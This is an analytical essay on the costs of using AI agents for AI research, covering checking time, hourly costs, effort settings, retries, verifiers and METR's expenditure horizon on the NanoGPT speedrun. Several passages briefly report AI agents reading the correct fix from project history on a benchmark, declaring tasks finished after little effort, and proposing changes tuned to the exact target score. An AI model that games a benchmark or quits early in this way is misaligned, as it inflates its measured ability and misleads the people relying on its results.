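More checking catches more errors, but it raises v. Lijo models a reviewer who weighs the two. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix and ten hours to deal with when missed, checking is worthwhile when more than about 0.85% of the agent's results contain errors. Above that level, a reviewer who checks the right amount leaves errors in about 0.85% of accepted results, so a better agent reduces checking time but not that share. Even a tenfold drop in the agent's error rate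 saves less than twelve minutes of checking per result.

People who trust an agent too much will look more productive than they are. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who believes the agent makes a tenth as many errors as it does saves about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Lijo tested this with an AI model that reviewed AI-written briefs about company accounts. When told that the drafts contained a tenth of their actual errors, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, up from none. Human reviewers may behave differently.

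Checking research can take compute as well as time, as it did when METR reran the NanoGPT programs. The calculation should include the cost of such reruns as well as vw.

### Ord's hourly cost

Ord's estimates of agents' hourly costs start from a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart shows the time horizon each model reaches under different spending limits per task. Ord drew lines of constant hourly cost across the chart and, for each model, found the line that just touches its curve. They touch at what Ord calls the sweet spot, where the model costs least per hour of human work. Beyond that point, each extra dollar lengthens the horizon by less and less. Ord also marked a saturation point, where a 10% rise in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

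At their sweet spots, the models cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3. They cost much more near the limit of their ability, where Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and GPT-5 cost $120, the same as the human engineer in METR's data. On tasks at its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord saw this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that METR's trend partly reflected growing spending on inference. If so, agents would be able to do long tasks well before it made economic sense to use them for those tasks.

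Some of these models would save money for a lab that pays more than $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $240 per attempt at a two-hour task, with an even chance of success. If explaining the task and checking the result takes half an hour, the lab breaks even at $60 per attempt for a $120-an-hour engineer, so GPT-5 is far too expensive. For a researcher at $750 an hour, the break-even price is $375, so GPT-5 saves money. o3 cost $525 for a task of an hour and a half, which is too expensive in both cases, since the break-even price at $750 an hour is $188.

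### The case that agents cost about 3% as much as people

A reply to Ord used METR's data on individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, it took the successful runs on tasks close to the model's 50% horizon, estimated their cost from their token counts, and divided that by the human expert's cost. The ratio was about 3% for frontier models and had not risen from one generation of models to the next. Among the tasks that models completed, longer ones did not have a higher ratio than shorter ones. Counting only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth of time horizons, which still doubled about every three months.

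Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between a spending limit and actual spending. A higher limit lets a model finish a few expensive tasks far longer than its horizon, which raises the horizon because METR's curve includes those tasks. Ord divided the limit by the horizon, so the resulting hourly cost reflects the most expensive tasks, though most runs cost far less. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method needs a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. According to the reply, the method overstates the typical cost of a successful run by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

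The reply's method gives a closer estimate of what a lab would pay, but 3% is probably too low. Agents tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length, and a median doesn't reflect the few very expensive runs that can make up much of a total bill. The 3% also covers only successful runs. Including failed runs changed the share little for most models but raised it for o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive. These corrections might multiply the figure several times, but it would have to rise more than thirtyfold for tokens to cost as much as people.

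If agents can do tasks three times as long each year and the cost per task also triples, the agent's cost stays the same fraction of the human cost. Ord's argument and the reply share this arithmetic and the premise that the cost per task has risen. They differ on whether that cost has grown faster than the length of the tasks.

In the three-hour example, the tokens for one attempt cost 3% as much as the researcher's time, and checking the attempt takes a sixth of that time. When rejected attempts are included, an accepted result costs 43% as much as it would if the researcher did the work. Tokens account for about 7 of those 43 percentage points, and checking accounts for the rest.

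Public figures for models newer than Ord's are scattered, but they suggest that tokens are still cheap for ordinary software work. Claude Opus 4.8 used 389,000 input tokens per resolved issue in *SWE-Proof*, which would cost about $2 at $5 per million. That figure includes failed attempts but not output tokens or checking. Research work costs more. OpenAI (2026) reports that its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices in mid-August, which is still less than the cost of an hour of the researcher's time at $750 an hour.

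### Why long tasks need more attempts

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, so the cost of an accepted result grows faster than the length of the task. Ord suggested a simple model of this in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, measured by how long a person would take. If T is its 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of h hours is

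p = 2^(−h/T).

In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The horizon for 80% success is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon as 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, and the 80% horizon is a little shorter than the model predicts.

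If each attempt, including checking, costs a fifth of what a person would cost for the same task, an accepted result costs 0.2 × 2^(h/T) times as much as the person, where h is the task's length and T is the agent's horizon. The agent is therefore cheaper only for tasks shorter than about 2.3 times its horizon, or 23 hours for an agent with a ten-hour horizon. If its tokens were free and checking still took a sixth of the task's length, that limit would rise only to 26 hours. Doubling the horizon instead would raise it to 46 hours.

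In this model, checking an agent's work along the way also reduces how much work it has to repeat. A task four times as long as the agent's horizon has a one-in-sixteen chance of success, so the agent needs sixteen attempts on average. If the researcher splits the task into four parts and checks each before the agent moves on, each part takes two attempts on average, and the agent does only as much work as two attempts at the whole task. The saving depends on being able to check each part separately, which is easy for a program with tests but hard for a research idea that nobody can judge until the final experiment.

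Ord has since revised the model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who found that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton fitted a curve with a second parameter, k, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if it declines. He found that k was about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, an agent's chance of completing a task four times its horizon is about 20% instead of 6%, so it needs about five attempts instead of sixteen. Its chance of completing a task a quarter of its horizon falls from 84% to 74%, which makes short tasks more expensive than in the first model.

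The data can't establish how reliable agents are on very short tasks. METR's curve fits about as well as Hamilton's but gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. A lab that wants to stop checking an agent's work on short tasks would have to measure the error rate itself. Lijo calculates that the lab would need 352 checked results with no errors to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%.

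Long tasks may fail because they are harder, rather than because they have more steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* argues that a task's length can be treated as a measure of its difficulty, like a chess rating, and that this explains the data about as well as the number of steps does. If long tasks fail because they contain something the agent can't do, splitting them up or retrying them wouldn't help much, and the lab would have to wait for a better model.

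### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) measured the expected cost of one correct answer, which is our formula without the cost of checking, and found that the lowest cost available from any model or human expert fell exponentially. List prices per token can hide this decline because a lab may charge the same for a new, more capable model as for the one it replaces, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet.

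If prices fell fivefold a year, o3's $350 an hour would drop below the engineer's $120 in about eight months. At that rate, an ability that is too expensive at first would become affordable within a year. But each new frontier model can do longer tasks, which need more tokens. Ord estimates that the number of tokens a model generates per task grew about 100,000-fold in the seven years that METR's data cover, while the models became about 4,000 times larger.

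High researcher pay gives labs a reason to keep spending on inference as its price falls. Suppose a $100 attempt at the three-hour task becomes ten times cheaper. With a researcher at $750 an hour, the cost of an accepted result falls from $1,033 to $837. The lab would do better to keep spending $100 per attempt, on a stronger model or ten times as many tokens, if that raised the success rate from 46% to more than 57%, because each failure avoided saves half an hour of checking at $750 an hour. With a junior researcher at $150 an hour, the success rate would have to reach 95%.

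## How much ability extra inference buys

A lab with highly paid researchers can afford to spend more on each attempt if the extra inference raises the chance of success enough. Whether it does depends on the task, the model and how the agent uses the budget.

Test-time compute scaling is the relation between how much inference a model uses on a task and how well it performs. OpenAI's o1 and o3 brought it to wide attention in 2024 and 2025 by reasoning at length before answering. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) separates three methods that people often treat as one: reasoning for longer, producing many complete answers and submitting one, and searching through partial answers step by step. Several agents can also share one task.

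In many tests, each doubling of spending adds about the same number of points until the gains fade. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes accuracy as growing with the logarithm of the number of tokens, up to a budget that depends on the task. If an agent solves 40% of tasks at $1 per task and every doubling adds five points, it reaches 45% at $2 and 60% at $16. The first five points cost an extra $1 per task, and the last five cost an extra $8.

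*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 open models and found that accuracy levelled off with moderate compute on simpler maths problems, but only with much more compute on competition maths and graduate-level science. More compute did not help with problems beyond a model's reasoning ability.

### Longer reasoning

Many models in 2026 have about five reasoning-effort settings. At a higher setting, an agent usually reasons more at each step and takes more steps. The table shows results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra. The results come from *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index combines tests of knowledge work, coding and science.

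| Effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

From low to medium effort, the score rose about 11 points per doubling of tokens. From high to max, tokens slightly more than doubled and the score rose two points. The average cost of a task rose from $1.42 at low effort to $6.24 at max.

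Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model from the same month, gained less from extra inference. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its output tokens grew elevenfold from low effort to max, while its score on an earlier version of the index rose from 58 to 66. Going from extra high to max raised the score by one point and the cost per task by 38%.

Extra effort can raise scores more on harder tasks, if the model is capable enough. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at max effort on FrontierCode Diamond, a set of difficult coding tasks. GPT-5.5 stayed near 5–6% at every setting. Longer working time can also help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, turned 24.9% of known software flaws into working attacks when it had two hours for each, and 33.7% when it had six.

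More inference effort can make results worse at the top settings. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* describes a coding test by the firm Vals.ai in which Claude Opus 5 scored 76.7% at low effort, 82% at medium, 89.8% at high, 88.3% at extra high and 88.4% at max. Vals.ai found that the top two settings tended to produce more complicated programs, which contained errors more often. The drop of about 1.5 points could be noise, but the extra spending did not improve the score.

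Much of the money spent at high effort goes to tasks the model could have solved cheaply. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models on four benchmarks at each model's available settings. On tasks a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the average cost of such a task on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems, rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. The number of model calls per task almost doubled, so the model also reprocessed its growing transcript more often.

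Switching reasoning off can also be expensive. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, needed 21.5 calls per task without reasoning, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost more than four times as much.

A model can also fail tasks at higher effort that it solves at lower effort. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from high to extra high on 89 command-line tasks, it solved five it had previously failed but failed eight it had previously solved. They ran each task only once per setting, and in a separate test with repeated runs, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. The losses therefore do not show that higher effort hurts, but a researcher who runs an agent once cannot count on getting the average gain.

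Some of the measured gain from extra inference comes from looking up the answer instead of working it out. The original SWE-Bench Pro gave agents each project's full history, which can include the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. An unsolved research problem has no fix to look up, so benchmarks with this flaw exaggerate how much extra effort would help a lab's research.

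### Many attempts and a way to choose between them

An agent can also attempt a task many times and submit the best result. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In practice the gain is smaller, because the attempts tend to fail on the same tasks.

*FC-SWE* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents, measured how many more tasks a model solved when it could try again after failing the benchmark's tests. The model solved 27.9% of tasks with one attempt, 36.3% with up to two, 48.1% with up to four and 58.0% with up to eight. Each doubling of the limit added 8 to 12 points and used only about 70% more tokens, because the model stopped once it had solved a task. If each attempt had had an independent 27.9% chance of success, four attempts would have solved 73% of the tasks. By the eleventh attempt, one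 more added less than a point.

Newer models can gain less from retries because they fail less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 88.0% of a set of software reverse-engineering tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to only 68.7%, so it still hadn't solved most of the tasks it failed on the first attempt.

These figures count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. A lab without perfect tests also has to identify the successful attempt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that an older open model, given enough samples, produced a correct answer to 98% of a set of maths problems, but submitting its most common answer gave an accuracy of only about 43%. This kind of voting fails when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly, and asking more models to judge may not help. On another set of maths problems,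 a third of the wrong answers were judged correct by at least six of eight AI judges.

A formula shows how much the checker matters. Let t be the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the agent submits a random answer from those that the checker accepts, its success rate after many attempts approaches

tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

With p = 0.46, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the limit is 88%. Four attempts already give 81%, so further attempts add little. On a harder task where p is 0.1, the same checker gives a limit of 50%, because there are so many more wrong answers that as many wrong answers as correct ones pass the check. Selection is therefore least reliable on the tasks where a lab would most like to use it. A lab can raise the limit with a better checker but not with more attempts.

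In experiments, too, small checker error rates remove much of the gain from extra attempts. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) used a small model that solved about 21% of school maths problems on one attempt. Choosing among 32 attempts with a perfect checker raised this to 77%. With 10% of the checker's verdicts reversed, accuracy fell to 53%, and with 30% reversed, to 29%.

If the agent submits whichever answer the checker scores highest, too many attempts can reduce accuracy. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that this happens when wrong answers vary widely in score. The more answers the agent generates, the more likely it is that a wrong one gets an unusually high score and is submitted.

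Some checks in AI research are quick and reliable. For example, a lab can time a faster version of a program and compare its output with the original's. A new training idea can be checked reliably only by running an experiment. A researcher could review the candidates instead, but reading eight of them for half an hour each would take four hours, longer than doing a three-hour task by hand.

### Search guided by a checker

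A search applies the checker during the task instead of at the end. The agent tries several versions of the next step, keeps the most promising one, and continues from there.

Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, so it completes the whole task on about 11% of attempts. If it makes four complete attempts and a perfect checker picks a correct one whenever there is one, the success rate rises to 37%. If the agent instead tries each step four times and the checker picks among those versions, the success rate is 98% for about the same number of tokens. But if the checker picks a wrong version one time in twenty, the success rate falls to about 60%, and it would fall further on a longer task.

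*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared several ways to use inference compute, including voting and a form of step-by-step search, across eight open models. The best method depended on the model, the difficulty of the problem and the compute budget.

In machine-learning research, an agent can search for improvements by changing a training program, measuring the result and keeping the change if it helps. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model is suited to this kind of research loop. However, each measurement may need a training run, so a search can use far more experiment compute than inference, as METR's agents did in the NanoGPT speedrun. A search that keeps every apparent gain will also keep some that are only noise.

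### Several agents at once

When several agents share a task, a lead agent usually divides it, the others work on their parts at the same time, and the lead agent combines the results. The lab pays for every agent's tokens, including those they use to read instructions and report back.

GPT-5.6 has a max setting, which gives one agent more time to reason and check its work, and an ultra setting, which by default coordinates four agents in parallel. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's standard results, ultra raised the score from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work), from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online), and from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro (security). OpenAI also ran sixteen agents on BrowseComp and SEC-Bench Pro. It reports that adding agents gave better results in less time on all three tests but used more tokens.

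Four agents gain only two to three points over one, partly because the single agent already did well. Parallel agents help most when a task has independent parts, such as searching many sources or testing many settings of a program, and help little when each step needs the result of the previous one. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* recommends them for complex tasks that divide cleanly into independent work. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of agents, or more than a thousand, but few research tasks have that many independent parts.

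### When a higher effort level pays

An accepted result costs (a + vw)/p, which is the agent's bill plus the cost of the researcher's review, divided by the chance of success. Suppose higher effort raises the bill from a₁ to a₂ and the success rate from p₁ to p₂. It lowers the cost of an accepted result when

p₂/p₁ > (a₂ + vw)/(a₁ + vw).

The success rate has to grow by a larger proportion than the combined cost of the agent and the review. The review costs the same at either setting, so a more expensive review makes the proportional rise in total cost smaller.

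Suppose higher effort raises the bill per attempt from $20 to $100, explaining and checking take half an hour, and the agent succeeds 46% of the time at the lower setting. The table gives the success rate the higher setting must exceed.

| Researcher's cost per hour | Attempt and review, lower effort | Attempt and review, higher effort | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $35 | $115 | Over 100% |
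| $150 | $95 | $175 | 85% |
| $500 | $270 | $350 | 60% |
| $750 | $395 | $475 | 55% |

When a researcher's time costs $750 an hour, a fivefold increase in the agent's bill raises the total cost by only 20%, so it pays for itself if the success rate rises from 46% to just over 55%. At $30 an hour, the total more than triples. Below about $96 an hour, even an agent that never failed would not be worth the extra money. This is the strongest link between high pay and expensive inference, because a lab with highly paid researchers can profitably buy small improvements that would waste money at an ordinary employer.

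The same rule can set the number of attempts. In the *FC-SWE* results, suppose the first attempt at a task costs $20, later attempts cost the same per token, automatic tests reject the failures, and a researcher spends half an hour on each task. If the researcher's time costs $30 an hour, a single attempt gives the lowest cost per solved task, $125. At $150 an hour, the best limit is four attempts, which cuts the cost per solved task from $341 with one attempt to $279. At $750 an hour, the best limit is ten, which cuts it from $1,416 to $810.

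The success rate needed to justify higher effort is lower if a person does the task after one failed attempt instead of running the agent again. At $750 an hour, a failure on a three-hour task then costs $2,250, so the extra $80 only has to raise the success rate by 3.6 points, from 46% to just under 50%. At $30 an hour, the three hours are worth only $90, so even a 100% success rate would still not justify the higher setting.

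Higher effort can also lengthen the review. If a more complicated result takes the $750-an-hour researcher six more minutes to check, that adds $75, almost as much as the extra tokens cost, and the success rate would have to rise above 64% instead of 55%. Vals.ai found that the top settings produce more complicated programs, which suggests that this cost is real, though nobody seems to have measured it.

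In Artificial Analysis' tests of Claude Opus 5 on simulated office projects, raising effort from high to max increased the cost per task from $10.41 to $17.79 and the share of quality requirements met from 56% to 58%. If we treat that share as a success rate and assume half an hour of review per attempt, max effort is worthwhile only if the reviewer's time costs more than about $390 an hour. This estimate is rough, since the two-point difference may partly be noise.

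The same rule applies to parallel agents. If four agents cost $80 where one costs $20, the total cost with researcher time at $750 an hour rises by 15%, but ultra's success rate on Terminal-Bench was only 3.5% higher in relative terms, so repeated attempts by one agent would be cheaper. If a failure instead meant three hours of manual work, the 3.1-point gain would be worth about $70, slightly more than the extra $60. Otherwise, the case for parallel agents depends on how much a lab values getting the result sooner.

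### Paying for speed

Labs sell faster inference at a higher price. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 in a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra at up to twice the speed for twice the price.

Suppose a run costs $20 and takes an hour. Fast mode adds $20 and saves up to 36 minutes. If a researcher at $750 an hour can do nothing else while waiting, saving all 36 minutes is worth $450. If the researcher switches to other work and loses only a twentieth of the waiting time, the saving is worth $22.50, still more than the extra $20. At $150 an hour, the researcher would have to lose more than a fifth of the waiting time for fast mode to be worth the extra $20.

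Fast mode speeds up only the model's own output. If an agent spends 30 minutes of an hour waiting for experiments, fast mode saves at most 18 minutes, and it saves little time on tasks that consist mostly of training runs.

Higher effort usually takes longer, and the delay can cost more than the tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 took 25.7 minutes per office project at high effort and 36.2 at max. If a researcher whose time costs $750 an hour sat waiting, the extra time would cost $131 and the extra tokens about $7. Max effort is therefore best suited to work an agent does overnight or alongside other tasks. When a person is waiting for each answer, a lower setting in fast mode is often a better use of the same money.

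### Matching effort to the task

The best effort setting varies by task and is hard for either a researcher or the model to predict. Sun and colleagues found that models could not reliably choose their own effort from the task description. A simpler method worked better, starting at the lowest setting and moving up only after a check showed that the attempt had failed. For every model and benchmark, this method solved at least as many tasks as always using the top setting, and it cost less for most of the models sold through an API.

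Starting at low effort and retrying failures at high effort relies on a cheap and accurate check. Suppose low effort costs $20 and succeeds 46% of the time, and high effort costs $100 and solves all the same tasks and some others. With an automatic test, starting low costs $20 plus a 54% chance of another $100, or $74 on average. But if a researcher at $750 an hour has to spend half an hour checking each attempt, starting low costs an average of $651, compared with $475 for going straight to high effort. If the researcher's time costs less than about $96 an hour, starting low is cheaper even with a human check. Highly paid researchers should therefore start low on work that a program can test and start high on work that they must judge themselves.

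With GPT-6, developers can also raise effort for a difficult step within a task and lower it for routine ones without losing the discount for stored text. For the preceding family, GPT-5.6, OpenAI recommended starting at medium effort and using max only for the hardest work where quality matters most.

Sending routine work to a cheaper model also saves money. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 84.36% on BrowseComp at extra-high effort, at a total cost of $33.27. Three months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 84.04% for $1.33, a twenty-fifth of the cost.

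The choice of model follows the same rule as the choice of effort. On OpenAI's internal index of AI research tasks, which includes debugging and improving training programs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%. Terra, the middle model, scored 56.3% at half Sol's price per token, and Luna scored 41.9% at a fifth of Sol's price. Suppose these scores are success rates, the models use the same number of tokens, Sol costs $20 per attempt and each review takes half an hour. If the reviewer's time costs $750 an hour, an accepted result costs about $680 with Sol or Terra and about $905 with Luna. At $150 an hour, Terra is the cheapest at $151, compared with $164 for Sol.

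Giving a weaker model more tokens does not reliably bring it up to the level of a stronger one. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) tested models on quantitative finance research, from reading a report to building and testing trading signals. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used about 2.7 times as many tokens as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored less than half as much. GPT-6.1 Terra came second to Sol while using half as many tokens and about a third of the time. A lab would do better to choose a capable enough model first, and then decide how much inference to run on it.

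## The budget at which people become cheaper again

The calculations so far apply to tasks where an attempt either succeeds or fails, but much of AI research is open-ended. Researchers can nearly always make a training program a little faster, for example, so a lab has to ask how much improvement the next dollar will buy. On such problems, agents tend to progress quickly at first and then slow down, while people progress more steadily. In July 2026 METR proposed a way to find the budget at which people catch up, and tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun.

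### The expenditure horizon

METR compares two curves. One shows how much a measure such as training speed improves as spending on an agent rises, including the cost of its tokens and the computing power for its experiments. The other shows how much improvement the same money would buy if spent on human work. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two curves meet.

Suppose an agent's first $500 cuts training time by 1%, and each further $500 brings half the gain of the one before, so the total approaches 2%. People cut training time by 0.2% for every $500. After $1,000, the agent has gained 1.5%, compared with 0.4% for people. The two totals are equal just below $5,000, which is the agent's expenditure horizon.

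A lab still shouldn't spend $5,000 on this agent. The fourth $500 buys only 0.125%, less than people would achieve for the same money. The lab does best to stop the agent after $1,500, when it has gained 1.75%, and then switch to people. Those gains would have cost $4,375 in human work, so the agent saves $2,875. METR calls this the cost saving and considers it a somewhat better guide to an agent's economic value than the horizon, but prefers the horizon because it is easier to explain and estimate. The two figures are close when an agent makes nearly all its gains at once and then stalls.

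Unlike the expenditure horizon, the time horizon records only whether an agent passes or fails, so it ignores partial progress, and it doesn't fix how much the agent may spend. The lack of a fixed budget matters little if the agent stops improving long before its bill approaches a person's pay, but a lot if it is still improving at that point. Another note, by METR (2026), describes a measure that fixes the score and finds the smallest budget that reaches it. That measure is useful for studying falling prices, but it is undefined for an agent that never reaches the score.

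### Why agents lead at small budgets

Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, even if the agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget. METR explains this with what it calls the apple-picking model, which it doesn't mean literally. Possible improvements are like apples on a tree, and agents can reach only some of them. An agent picks those apples more cheaply than a person would, but a second run finds few left. People can reach the others, so they overtake the agent as the budget grows.

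The model also predicts that past work by agents makes the next agent look worse relative to people, while past work by people doesn't change that comparison. People take on problems of every difficulty, so the mix of easy and hard ones left stays about the same, but agents remove only the problems they can solve. A lab that runs agents on the same program every day should therefore expect the expenditure horizon to shrink until a better AI model arrives.

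METR drew on a pattern from two earlier studies. In both RE-Bench (2024), METR's own set of open-ended machine-learning tasks, and PaperBench (2025), OpenAI's test of replicating research papers, agents did better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones. The agents in those studies are long out of date, and neither study rated them by the budget at which people overtook them.

People become cheaper again at some budget only while agents' returns diminish faster than people's. If an agent stayed cheaper than people at every budget, it would have no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this held across all of frontier AI research, many definitions would count it as automated AI research. Researchers could then describe agents by the cost of each further 1%, as METR describes people.

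### What a 1% speedup costs in human work

Speedrun contestants all use a server with eight GPUs and must train a language model to the same score on text it hasn't seen. They can change almost everything else about the training program. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The early records mostly applied known techniques and cost around $200 in labour per 1% improvement. METR based its human line on records from January 2025 onwards, which it believes are mostly original.

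METR estimated the labour behind each 1% of speedup in two ways. It interviewed two prolific contributors, who said that six of their records had taken between 5 and 40 hours each. Those records took 142 hours in total for a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each record from the code and discussion, which gave an average of 10 hours per 1%. For the six records from the interviews, the model's total was about 37% below the contributors' total, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, giving about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, METR's assumption for a junior researcher, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

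The human line is straight because the cost of a 1% speedup stayed roughly constant as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Economists often assume that ideas get harder to find. In a common version of this assumption, each doubling of speed multiplies the cost of the next 1% by 2^β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. METR's data imply that β is close to zero over this range, although METR doubts that this would hold over a wider one.

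The estimate of 16 hours is uncertain, and probably too low. The model's estimates matched the contributors' own only weakly. For one record, a contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experiments where the model estimated about seven. Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, which leave little trace in the final code. One contributor also reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over 18 records, or 28 hours per record, which is more than the average of 24 hours per record in the interviews. If the other contributors did as much background work, the true cost of 1% would be roughly twice METR's figure.

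METR left out the contributors' computing costs because they were small. The contributor with 18 records spent about $3,000 on GPUs, or around $170 per record, compared with about $3,600 for 24 hours of work at $150 an hour. One contributor told METR that the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute.

### What the agents achieved

METR started six models from record 78, set in March 2026 with a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each run could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and GPUs over five days. METR urged the agents to continue, because they often say they are finished after little effort. The agents could time a program as often as they liked, and METR afterwards reran each apparent improvement more than 40 times.

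GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so METR put the low end of its horizons at $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making the program about 1.5% faster, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1%. Each gain saved about one second of training time, as much as one to two typical human records. At $2,500 per 1%, people would have made the same gains for about $3,750 and $2,500, far less than the cost of a whole run.

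Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so a $10,000 run would typically include only $1,000 to $3,000 of inference. The agents mostly replaced human thought with trial and error on GPUs. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the program, largely combinations of a few settings.

The contest's maintainer, who decides which changes enter the shared program, reviewed the agents' work and judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to accept. Those ideas produced roughly 60% of the speedup for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5. If those shares applied throughout each run, counting only acceptable work would cut the horizons to at most about $2,000 for Opus 4.8 and $1,150 for GPT-5.5.

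The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the GPUs, which saved about 0.4%. The agent found this by examining how long each training step took. Opus 4.8's most valuable idea shortened the training schedule and gave a larger share of it to the last stage, which uses longer passages of text. Two of the rejected ideas depended too closely on the exact target score. One kept training past the planned end until the model reached the target, and the other froze part of the model when it came very close. The maintainer described most of the agents' changes as "fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models than typical human contributions.

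Human contributors put about 1,650 hours into the speedrun, worth about $250,000 at $150 an hour, so METR concluded that agents working alone had contributed little to its progress so far.

### The same agents at frontier pay

METR's wage of $150 an hour is far below the average pay at frontier labs. At $625 an hour, close to the full cost of Anthropic's average employee, sixteen hours of work cost $10,000. METR recalculated the horizons of the two best models for human costs of $1,000 and $10,000 per 1%. The expenditure horizon lies on the human line, so dividing it by the human cost of 1% gives the agent's percentage gain at that budget.

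| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Hourly cost, if 1% takes 16 hours | Opus 4.8's horizon | Its gain by then | GPT-5.5's horizon | Its gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $63 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $156 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $625 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Raising the human cost from $2,500 to $10,000 per 1% more than quadruples both horizons because it makes the agents' work worth more money, but the agents get little more done with the larger budgets. Opus 4.8 had done the equivalent of about 21 hours of human work at $3,300 and about 23 hours at $14,400. The $14,400 is above the $10,000 limit on a run, so METR presumably extended the curve beyond what it measured.

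As human work gets more expensive, the saving from using the agent grows much more than the agent's contribution does. If human work costs $10,000 per 1% gain, the first $3,300 spent on Opus 4.8 produced gains that would have cost $13,200 in human work, a saving of $9,900. At $2,500 per 1%, the same spending only broke even. Raising the spending from $3,300 to $10,000 would add about 0.12%, which is worth only $1,200 even at the higher human cost. Even a lab that pays $625 an hour should therefore stop this agent long before it reaches its horizon.

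Cutting the human cost from $2,500 to $1,000 per 1% shortens Opus 4.8's horizon by 96%, because the agent's gains after the first $120 come too slowly to keep it ahead of the cheaper human work.

These figures assume that a researcher who costs $625 an hour needs the same sixteen hours as one who costs $150. If the more expensive researcher works four times as fast, a 1% speedup still costs about $2,500, and Opus 4.8's horizon stays at about $3,300. If they work twice as fast, a 1% speedup costs $5,000, and the horizon is between $6,600 and $7,200.

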